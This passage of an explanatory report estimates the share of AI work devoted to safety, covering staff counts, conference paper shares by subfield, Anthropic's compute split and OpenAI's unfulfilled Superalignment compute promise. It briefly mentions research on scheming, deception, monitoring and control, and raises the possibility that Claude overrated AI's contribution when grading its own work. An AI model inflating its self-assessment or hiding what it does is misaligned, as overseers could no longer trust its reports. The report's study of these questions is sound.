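| Total | 85 | about 373 |

The difference in dates explains little of this gap. At McAleese's growth rate, six months would raise the count from 85 to about 94. Even if the three companies had doubled their safety teams over the winter, the count would have reached only 170.

Definitions probably explain most of it. McAleese counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and inferred their size partly from their published research. When a reader said the company figures looked surprisingly small, he conceded that they could be underestimates and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. His method would miss people who test a model before release, build filters against misuse or investigate abusive accounts, because few of them write papers. Mentat lists red-teaming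 (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy among the jobs that "safety" can cover. McAleese's non-technical list adds ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, bringing his total for the companies to 105.

OpenAI accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the two counts. The reported figures for DeepMind and Anthropic are about two and a half times McAleese's, a difference that a somewhat wider definition and some undercounting could easily explain. For OpenAI, the reported figure is 13 times his. Part of that must be McAleese's error, since OpenAI's Superalignment team alone had about 20 people in 2023, according to Jan Leike, who led it at the time. But a company that serves hundreds of millions of people also needs a large staff to deal with misuse, and many of the 200 probably do that work, which is safety work in the broad sense but much of which is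 not research.

### From headcounts to ratios

If the reported figures are right, 373 of 11,000 employees work on safety. That is 3.4 per cent, or one safety worker for about every 28 other employees. This share is much higher than Hinton's ratio of 99 to 1 implies, but the 28 include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, whom his ratio leaves out.

The companies do not say how many of their staff are researchers, but their job advertisements give some idea of how few they need compared with other staff. For the Epoch AI study *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that the leading developers were advertising in early March. Research made up 12 per cent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, while sales and related work, including engineers who help customers adopt the products, made up 31 and 28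 per cent. They also report that OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3 per cent of its total, so it must have had around 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Researchers are probably a larger share of the existing staff than of the openings, because the rush to hire salespeople is recent. A year earlier, sales jobs were 17 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 18 per cent at OpenAI. Many engineers also work on making models more capable. The study does not divide the research jobs into safety and capabilities.

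The best one can do is to try several assumptions about how many of the 11,000 employees do research of either kind.

| Assumed researchers among 11,000 staff | Ratio if 85 work on safety | Ratio if all 373 do safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 (10%) | 12 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3,300 (30%) | 38 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 5,500 (50%) | 64 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 11,000 (everyone) | 128 to 1 | 28 to 1 |

Each ratio compares the remaining researchers with the safety researchers. The ratios in the last column are minimums, because some of the 373 are surely not researchers. Those in the middle column are probably too high, because 85 is an older figure and looks like an undercount. With 85 safety researchers, the ratio reaches 99 to 1 only if 8,500 of the 11,000 employees do research, which is hard to believe of companies hiring so many salespeople. A ratio between 10 to 1 and 60 to 1 fits the evidence better.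 Safety researchers would still be heavily outnumbered, but by less than Hinton's figure suggests.

Mentat mentions reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff in 2026. If all the new hires worked in sales, the share of its staff working on safety would fall by almost half without any change in its research.

Hinton's ratio looks more realistic for the world as a whole, though the number of people working on capabilities is even less certain than the number working on safety. Given McAleese's figure of 604 technical safety FTEs, a ratio of 99 to 1 would mean about 60,000 capabilities researchers. In 2022, Todd put their number above 100,000. McAleese thought it was far lower because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, used employee profiles to estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States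 were developing AI systems in March 2026. That would be about 860 for each of McAleese's technical FTEs, not counting developers in other countries. But CSET includes everyone with specialised skills who designs, trains, fine-tunes, scales or deploys AI, and some of that work, such as adapting a model to detect fraud at a bank, has little to do with the race that worries Hinton.

The worldwide ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers may also be rising. One of McAleese's readers thought that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025 and a doubling in the number of machine-learning papers roughly every two years. The papers are the better evidence, because OpenAI's growth includes its sales force. If capabilities research grows by 35 per cent a year and safety research by 21 per cent,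 the ratio doubles in a little over six years, or in about nine if safety research grows at Kidd's figure of 25 per cent. Neither calculation includes the research that AI agents now do, which headcounts can't measure.

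## How many AI papers are about safety

About 2 per cent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety, broadly defined. At three leading conferences, the share of papers about safety, narrowly defined, rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Papers are easier to count than people, but counting them misses unpublished research.

### Two per cent of all AI research

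The first figure comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which found about 30,000 safety articles from those six years. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that period. ETO describes its safety numbers as estimates.

No journal or library category marks out AI safety, so ETO wrote its own definition. An article counts if it is mainly about making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. That covers alignment, explaining a model's decisions, bias, testing, and robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. It also covers keeping self-driving cars from hitting people, which McAleese left out of his headcount. It excludes most research on privacy and philosophical arguments about what fairness is. Methods for making AI more accurate don't count either, even though an accurate system causes fewer accidents.

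Staff at CSET, ETO's parent organisation, labelled a sample of articles by hand using this definition. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74 per cent of the time. The rules labelled a much larger set of articles, and a classifier trained on those labels sorted all the English-language AI articles in ETO's collection. Mistakes in the rules can pass into the classifier, which ETO admits produces false positives.

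An earlier estimate from the same university was much lower. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map that groups papers by the work they cite. They looked for groups devoted to robustness, to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or to teaching a system its goals through human example and feedback. They found eight such groups, which held 15,197 papers, or 0.8 per cent of the more than 1.9 million papers in all the AI groups. Some of the 15,197 had nothing to do with safety, and the count missed safety papers in other groups.

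The safety share varies more between countries than between counting methods. Semafor, which first reported ETO's finding, wrote that safety made up 5 per cent of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 and 1 per cent of those by Chinese authors. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and if those resemble the Chinese papers it did count, including them would lower the world figure. Semafor also pointed out that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity that wants more safety research and might prefer a low figure. But ETO chose a broad definition of safety, which raises the figure.

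ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* extended the data to the end of 2023 and found about 45,000 safety articles over six years. Safety's share was still about 2 per cent, because the rest of AI research had grown too. The two periods overlap by five years, so a recent rise would barely change the figure. Safety articles were cited 28 times on average, against 16 for AI articles in general, so they received about 3.5 per cent of all citations.

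In the newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21 per cent of the world total, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, or 12 per cent. These shares imply a world total of about 56,000. Over the period, annual output grew by 66 per cent in the United States and by 365 per cent in China. Tsinghua University in Beijing now has more highly cited safety articles than any other institution.

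Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts and appliances, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, with 93, because ETO defines safety broadly. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, largely because they are young and publish much of their research on their own websites, which a collection of scholarly articles doesn't cover well.

### Eight per cent at the main conferences

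In machine learning, researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and the most prestigious are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026, a group of researchers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced models and from misalignment
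- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities, which took in everything else

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper. The first class, which is close to the narrow sense of safety, contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
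|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

The group published these figures before NeurIPS 2026. That conference will add to the number of safety papers but may not change their share much, because the share has been similar at all three conferences.

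Hinton's ratio of 99 to 1 was almost exactly right for 2022, the last full year before he said it. By 2026 it was too high by a factor of nine. Some of the non-safety papers are about fairness or reliability, so the ratio of capabilities papers to safety papers is a little lower still.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found nearly the same rise in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, which covered language research and AI ethics as well as machine learning. Safety's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 6.4 per cent in 2025. That year, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213.

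This is a good check on the arithmetic but a weaker one on the judgements behind it, because well over half of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences, the four classes are similar, and the language models that sorted the papers belong to the same DeepSeek family. Silva also had a model from a different family repeat part of the work. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper concerned either safety or ethics, but less often on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count. Where they differed on any label, a human reader agreed with the original model in 96 of 131 cases.

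### What the safety papers are about

Most of the growth has been in a few subfields. The table lists the largest ones and several small ones directly relevant to Hinton's worry.

| Subfield | What it studies | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to pursue intended aims | 457 | 398 |
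| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers against misuse | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could do serious harm | 55 | 11 |
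| Monitoring | Watching a model for bad behaviour | 53 | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide what they are doing | 34 | 14 |
| Control | Preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it | 9 | 2 |

The four largest subfields account for 73 per cent of the safety papers in the three-conference count. Adversarial robustness had the most papers until 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The numbers for the small subfields are unreliable. One count includes five times as many dangerous-capability papers as the other, though both include almost no papers on control.

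How accurate Hinton was depends on how one treats the big subfields. The last five rows of the table are closest to the work on AI takeover that he had in mind. In the three-conference count they total 315 papers over eight years, or one in every 177, so by that standard his estimate of the share was too high. But counting only those rows seems too strict, because interpretability researchers often say they want to catch a model that is planning something, and alignment training is an attempt to make sure it never does. It is probably too lenient to include every paper from these two subfields, since better-trained models are also better products and many researchers study the inside of a network out of curiosity.

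### Who writes them

The group behind the three-conference count also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found links in about 600. The training programme MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's number is somewhat inflated because the model credited papers to universities and institutes more readily than to companies. When every paper with at least one author from an organisation is counted, companies rank highest, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, more than any other charitable funder. The Long-Term Future Fund was second, with ten.

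Most of the growth was in safety papers with no link to an organisation or funder on the list. These rose from four of nine papers in 2019 to 804 of the 954 with available text in 2026, while linked papers rose from five to 150. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, and the list may omit new organisations, but neither could explain so large a difference.

This supports the critic from Berkeley who objected that McAleese had counted the staff of safety organisations rather than the people who work on safety. But it doesn't provide a better headcount, because most authors seem to write about safety only occasionally. In a similar collection of conference papers, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 9,634 authors who had written about safety but not ethics, of whom only 1,233 had written more than one such paper.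 That is not far from the 1,000 or so full-time researchers that McAleese's corrected list suggests, although the two groups surely overlap only in part.

### What three companies publish

Conference papers provide little information about how the frontier companies divide their own research. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) tried to measure this from the companies' websites. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He used Google's Gemini model to estimate from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a publication as safety if the estimated probability of that was above 50%, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

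The AI safety community generally believes that Anthropic cares most about safety, with OpenAI and DeepMind some way behind. Finke found that the share of research devoted to safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. He thought someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equal.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year, so two or three announcements could change its trend, and the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly do. Finke also warned that the sources differ, because a company's front page shows the posts it wants people to read, whereas an index lists whatever its researchers produce. He therefore thought DeepMind's share was the best guide to how its researchers spend their time.

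Readers found a more serious problem with the Anthropic figures. Finke had not searched the separate alignment blog where the company publishes much of its safety research. One reader listed about 15 missing posts, including a study of how models pass traits to each other through seemingly unrelated data, and the results of a joint exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Several of the missing posts date from 2025, so adding them would raise Anthropic's share most in the years when Finke saw it fall, and the decline may well disappear. Finke accepted the point and said he would probably do a second version.

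DeepMind does far more research in fields such as biology than its two rivals do, and it can publish that work freely because doing so reveals nothing about Gemini. Counting these papers makes safety look like a small part of DeepMind's output, even if safety gets a substantial share of its work on language models.

A critic objected that all three companies hardly ever publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke replied that he would have expected successful results to be published after six months or so. The critic answered that they mostly aren't, and that only someone with access to unpublished work could say what share of research goes to safety. The critic seems to be right. Finke himself had doubted how closely his measurements matched what he wanted to know.

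### Why the counts differ

| Count | Papers covered | Years | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI research with an English abstract | 2017–2022 | Broad, without most privacy research | About 2% |
| Toner and Acharya | All AI research, grouped by citations | To 2021 | Three technical areas | 0.8% |
| Three-conference count | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | Narrow | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
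| Silva | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow | 3.1% overall, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, with workshops | 2020–2025 | Narrow, plus robustness and explainability | 2.8 to 3.4% overall |
| Stanford HAI | Four general conferences | 2025 | "Responsible AI", with fairness and privacy | About 8% |

ETO's broad definition gives a smaller share (2 per cent) than the narrow one (8 per cent), mostly because the figures cover different periods. From 2019 to 2022, only 0.7 per cent of papers at the three conferences were about safety in the narrow sense, so in those years the broad definition did produce the larger share. ETO also divides by a much bigger field. Its total includes papers by people who use AI to grade fruit or read X-rays, few of whom would submit to ICML. The conferences are the fairer comparison for testing a remark about the people who make AI better.

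Stanford HAI's finding is harder to reconcile with the other counts. It searched conference papers for keywords related to responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, and found that about 8 per cent of papers at the general conferences matched, much the same share as in 2019. Safety may have grown while the other topics shrank. But in Silva's count, safety and ethics made up 10.6 per cent of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences in 2025, even without work on reliability. The keyword search therefore probably misses many papers, and it would miss more each year if researchers coined new terms faster than Stanford added them to its list.

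Language models can classify a paper that uses unfamiliar words, but they still rely on how its authors describe it. A researcher who would have called a paper "robustness of text classifiers" in 2019 might call it "jailbreak defence for frontier models" today, which could change its classification even if the research is much the same. Nobody has measured how much of the rise since 2023 is due to relabelling. Relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the rise, since safety papers at the three conferences increased more than sevenfold in two years and some of the problems they address hardly existed before.

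### What secrecy and omissions do to the share

Because companies keep some capabilities research secret, safety makes up a larger share of published papers than of all AI research. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the proportion of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen noticeably since, perhaps because companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

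Secrecy can distort the conference figures only to a limited extent. If companies had held back 6,000 capabilities papers in 2026, half as many as ICLR and ICML accepted, and published all of their safety work, safety's true share would be 5.6 per cent instead of 8.3. It would fall to 1 per cent only if they had held back about 88,000. Secrecy can't explain the rise in safety's share either, because the total number of accepted papers nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025. The distortion could be far greater for a single company, since most of its capabilities research may be secret, so Finke's shares are much less informative than the conference ones.

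Leaving out reports, blog posts and preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) probably makes the estimate of safety's share too low, because safety researchers use all three heavily. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because nobody has reviewed them and because many are later published as conference papers, so they would be counted twice. A separate collection that includes preprints has close to 4,000 safety papers since 2020, against 2,319 at the three conferences from 2020 to 2026. Its compiler started with about 350 known safety papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude to pick out the relevant ones. He thought most of the resulting papers were insubstantial. The omission may also matter less than it seems, because capabilities researchers post preprints and technical reports too, and a fair comparison would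 have to include those. It matters most for small subfields. Control research may be less rare than its nine conference papers suggest if its researchers prefer to publish elsewhere.

Papers also differ enormously in how much compute they use. A doctoral student's experiment on one rented chip counts as one paper, and so does a project that used thousands of chips for a month. Even a complete list of publications would therefore not show how much of the companies' compute goes to safety.

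## How much computing power companies give to safety

In one week of July 2026, safety took about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research. That is well above the 1 per cent that Hinton cites, but well below the one-third he wants the law to require. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent to a single safety team, but the team reportedly never received it.

All of these shares depend on how one classifies work that makes a model both safer and more useful.

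### Why compute became a measure of effort

Researchers test most ideas about AI by running experiments. To test a new training method, they have to train models with and without it, often at several sizes. A team that can't get the chips can't find out whether its method works, but a headcount still includes all its researchers. Outsiders can also check compute more easily than most things a company does, because it leaves traces in power contracts and chip sales. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

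AI agents have made headcounts even less informative. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, writing and running code as it goes, and staff pages don't list agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude went from writing a few per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before February 2025 to writing more than 80 per cent by May 2026. In a March poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its best model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

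If AI agents quadrupled everyone's output, the ratio of capabilities research to safety research would stay the same. The ratio would change if one side got more out of the agents or had more compute to run them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes statistics on the subject, lists as an open question whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research.

AI agents do best when someone has set a clear goal and a way to score it. Speed is easy to score, but it is much harder to score whether an agent has made a model trustworthy. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, the model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Mythos Preview made that code about 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

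### How Anthropic arrived at 26 per cent

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. The paper also covers the division of compute, and Anthropic wants the public and governments to be able to follow both.

Anthropic defined "led" using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates with people. At AL4, it leads, which means it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The 26 per cent is the share of work at AL4, up from about 1 per cent or less early in the year. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

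*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic rated the work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

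So Claude both gathered the evidence about its own contribution and graded it. If the model tends to overrate what AI does, it could have done so at both steps. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean guide to the measurements, writes that outsiders could rely on the figure only if companies shared a method and a third party or another company's model checked Claude's grading. If Anthropic rated the earlier work in the same way, the steep rise is probably more reliable than the level, because a constant bias would have inflated both figures.

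Outside evidence also points to a large effect. AP (2026) reported in November that METR, an independent monitoring group, had found Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also said that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. METR agrees that AI is speeding up the work, which is some reassurance, but readers can't use its report to check the 26 per cent.

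### A safety project run by agents

AI agents also do safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from beginning to end. The safety problem Claude worked on was, roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People will face a version of this problem if AI becomes better than they are at the work they are supposed to check.

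The project had a clear measure of success. At the bottom was the score that the weak supervisor gets by itself. At the top was the score that the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. A good method lets the strong model come close to the top even though it learns only from the weak supervisor. The result is the fraction of the gap that the method recovers:

fraction recovered = (score achieved − bottom score) ÷ (top score − bottom score)

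Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent on a test and the strong model could score 80. A method that gets the strong model to 70 recovers half the gap. Two human researchers, working for about a week, recovered roughly 23 per cent of the gap, which in this example would be a score of 64.6. The agents recovered 97 per cent, which would be a score of 79.4.

Anthropic left the agents to propose hypotheses, test them, share their findings with other agents working in parallel, and try again. Together they worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working a normal week would have put in a total of about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. The comparison is still impressive, because few companies could hire an AI researcher for $22.50 an hour, let alone enough of them to do ten weeks' work in parallel.

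However, the method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is a large part of research when nobody yet knows what success would look like. The demonstration shows that a company can quickly turn compute into safety research once it has a well-defined problem, but it provides much less evidence about how to find such problems.

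A headcount would include the people who set up this project but none of the 800 hours of work that followed, while a measure of compute would include the $18,000. As agents take over more research, headcount will become a worse measure of how much a safety team can do, and its compute budget will become a better one.

### Six per cent of research compute

Anthropic measured its compute use from 13 to 20 July 2026 and found that about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research. The total excludes compute used to answer customers' requests. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic called the figure conservative because it had classed work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally.

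On these figures, the ratio of other research to safety research is nearly 16 to 1. This is far below Hinton's 99 to 1, although he originally applied that ratio to people. Anthropic would have to raise the safety share more than fivefold to reach the one-third he wanted.

Safety researchers who get a small share of a frontier company's compute have less than their colleagues but still far more than a typical academic. If Anthropic devoted half of its compute to research, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, safety research would get 3 per cent of the company's total. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, that would be equivalent to about 36,000 H100 chips, or 9,000 times what the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use at once.

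The safety share of research compute leaves out some safety work that isn't research, such as programs that check customers' requests for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of how a company might report its compute, with separate entries for research and for these programs. The invented company in the example uses 4 per cent of all its compute for the programs, the same amount as for research with minimal effects on capability. A company like that could double the compute it uses for these programs without changing that share.

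A week is also a short time to measure. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research, of which safety research uses 6 and a large training run uses 40. When the run ends, the company might give those 40 units to customers. Safety's share of research compute would then rise to 10 per cent, even though safety research still used 6 units. The week Anthropic measured in July may have been typical or unusual. A series of figures would show which, and the company plans to publish its measures regularly.

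Safety accounted for 12 per cent of the compute used in AI-led research, twice the overall figure of 6 per cent. AI-led work therefore can't have used more than half of the research compute, because its safety part alone would then have exceeded 6 per cent of the total. If it used a quarter, the safety share in the remaining three-quarters was 4 per cent. Anthropic seems to hand safety projects to agents more readily than other work, or at least to give those projects more of the agents' compute. One possible reason is that people still closely direct the largest training runs, which would add a lot of capabilities compute to the work that AI doesn't lead.

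Anthropic warns against treating the 6 per cent as a measure of its whole safety effort. According to IT之家, it argues that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is plausible, because a researcher can study the inside of a finished model, or test whether it lies, without paying to train it again. The April project cost less than many companies spend on a conference. A safety team could therefore have a much smaller compute budget than an equally large and busy team that trains frontier models.

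But low use of compute is weak evidence that safety research needs little of it. Researchers design experiments to fit the chips they can get, so a team with few chips will choose questions that small experiments can answer. The part of the April project that needed little compute went well, but the method had trouble with larger models. The next step would presumably be to find out what works on a model the size of those that people use, which takes far more compute. Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing if its safety researchers regularly left compute unused.

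Outsiders can't yet check the split themselves. Park suggests that Anthropic would first have to publish its category definitions with the figures and let someone rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them similar access to its own risk assessment teams. It also expects the figures to change if the leading companies agree to slow down together.

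None of the other companies CBS asked in 2025 would give a figure for safety's share of their compute. OpenAI has since published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it learns to be an assistant. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the same trend for Anthropic's models in December 2026. A falling loss shows that the models are getting better, but not how much compute went to safety, so neither company's curve can be compared with the 6 per cent.

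### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI had set itself a much higher target three years earlier. In July 2023, it announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, for use over four years.

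The promise was vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fixed stock of compute, but the capacity of the data centres OpenAI rented grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the stock was about the size of the 2023 capacity, 20 per cent of it would have been only about 2 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The stock might have been larger, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. The commitment could be even smaller if "over four years" meant that the 20 per cent was a total for the team to use up gradually, which would average 5 per cent of the original stock each year.

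OpenAI apparently did not keep its promise to the team, however that promise is interpreted. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) writes that OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources, citing an earlier investigation by Jeremy Kahn, also of Fortune. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

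Leike's complaint is the best evidence against the idea that safety research needs little compute. His team studied how to supervise models stronger than their supervisors, the problem that Claude's agents took up two years later, and it ran short of compute even though it was small. But one team's experience can't establish how much compute safety research needs in general, and Leike was not a neutral source, because he had just resigned over priorities.

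Leike moved to Anthropic and announced that his new team there would work on much the same problems, including automated alignment research. OpenAI's safety research continued after the Superalignment team ended, so the team's fate doesn't show what share of compute safety got afterwards. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from its announcements whether the team had received the compute it was promised, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people talked to a reporter. Anthropic's disclosure is a measurement of one past week and doesn't commit the company to anything.

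### Work that serves both aims

Every figure for the share of a company's compute that goes to safety depends on someone sorting its experiments into safety and capabilities. Training on human feedback is the standard example of work that is hard to classify, but many other techniques are hard to classify too.

After pretraining, developers put a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and actions. Kaplan says this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. The same stage therefore makes a model both more capable and safer. Its computing power is hard to divide between the two purposes, even in proportion to the tasks, because practice at following instructions in a coding task may also make the model better at following safety rules, and a model that admits its mistakes is more useful to a programmer.

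This mixed category can easily matter more to a company's reported safety share than the work that is purely about safety. Suppose 6 per cent of a company's research compute goes to work that only improves safety, 15 per cent to work that improves both safety and capability, and 79 per cent to work that only improves capability. The company can truthfully report a safety share of either 6 per cent or 21 per cent, depending on whether it counts the mixed work as safety.

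*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined whether safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. If they don't, a company can make a model more capable and present its better scores as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

They looked at how dozens of language models did on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. From these results they calculated one capabilities score per model, using the weighted combination of tests that best captured the differences between models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A correlation of 1 means that the safety benchmark puts the models in the same order as the capabilities score, 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

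Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities scores, including tests of moral knowledge and truthfulness and some older tests of robustness to altered text. The correlations were low or negative for other tests, including some for bias and resistance to jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model break its rules). For tests of dangerous knowledge about weapons, the correlation was strongly negative because more capable models had more of this knowledge.

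The choice of measure could matter as much as the subject. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09, because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability closely, while a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy did not.

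They concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that more capable models don't solve by themselves. That is sensible advice for finding neglected work, but a benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still be relevant to safety. A more truthful model may well be safer, even if it became more truthful by learning more facts. The correlations also describe differences between finished models, so a manager can't use them to tell whether an experiment planned for next week will improve safety, capability or both.

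Later attempts to measure compute have had to decide how to classify work that serves both safety and capabilities, and they mostly count it as capabilities. Anthropic did so for work that advanced the two aims equally. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capability, even when the work also helps safety. Work that mostly helps safety but makes a model slightly more useful could therefore count as safety under Anthropic's rule but would count as capabilities under theirs. Anthropic's 6 per cent is conservative compared with a count that treats all mixed work as safety, but Dean and Larsen's rule might produce a lower figure from the same week's records.

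### Defining a capabilities activity

The most detailed attempt to draw the line comes from people who want to limit how much compute companies may use to make AI more capable. Such a limit is one form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI. It needs a rule for which work counts towards it, and *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes one.

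They want a definition of capabilities activities that meets three conditions. First, cutting the compute spent on these activities should slow AI progress substantially. Second, it should still do so when companies relabel or rearrange their work to escape the limit. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on what the definition covers, even if they disagree about how much a given project improves capabilities.

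The simplest definition that meets all these conditions counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some work, including what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development. Companies could then put the compute they save into safety. They could also keep giving outsiders access to their models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. To keep the exemptions from becoming loopholes, Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capabilities than exempt one that advances capabilities. They are also willing to ignore projects that use very little compute.

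These principles can be applied to three projects.

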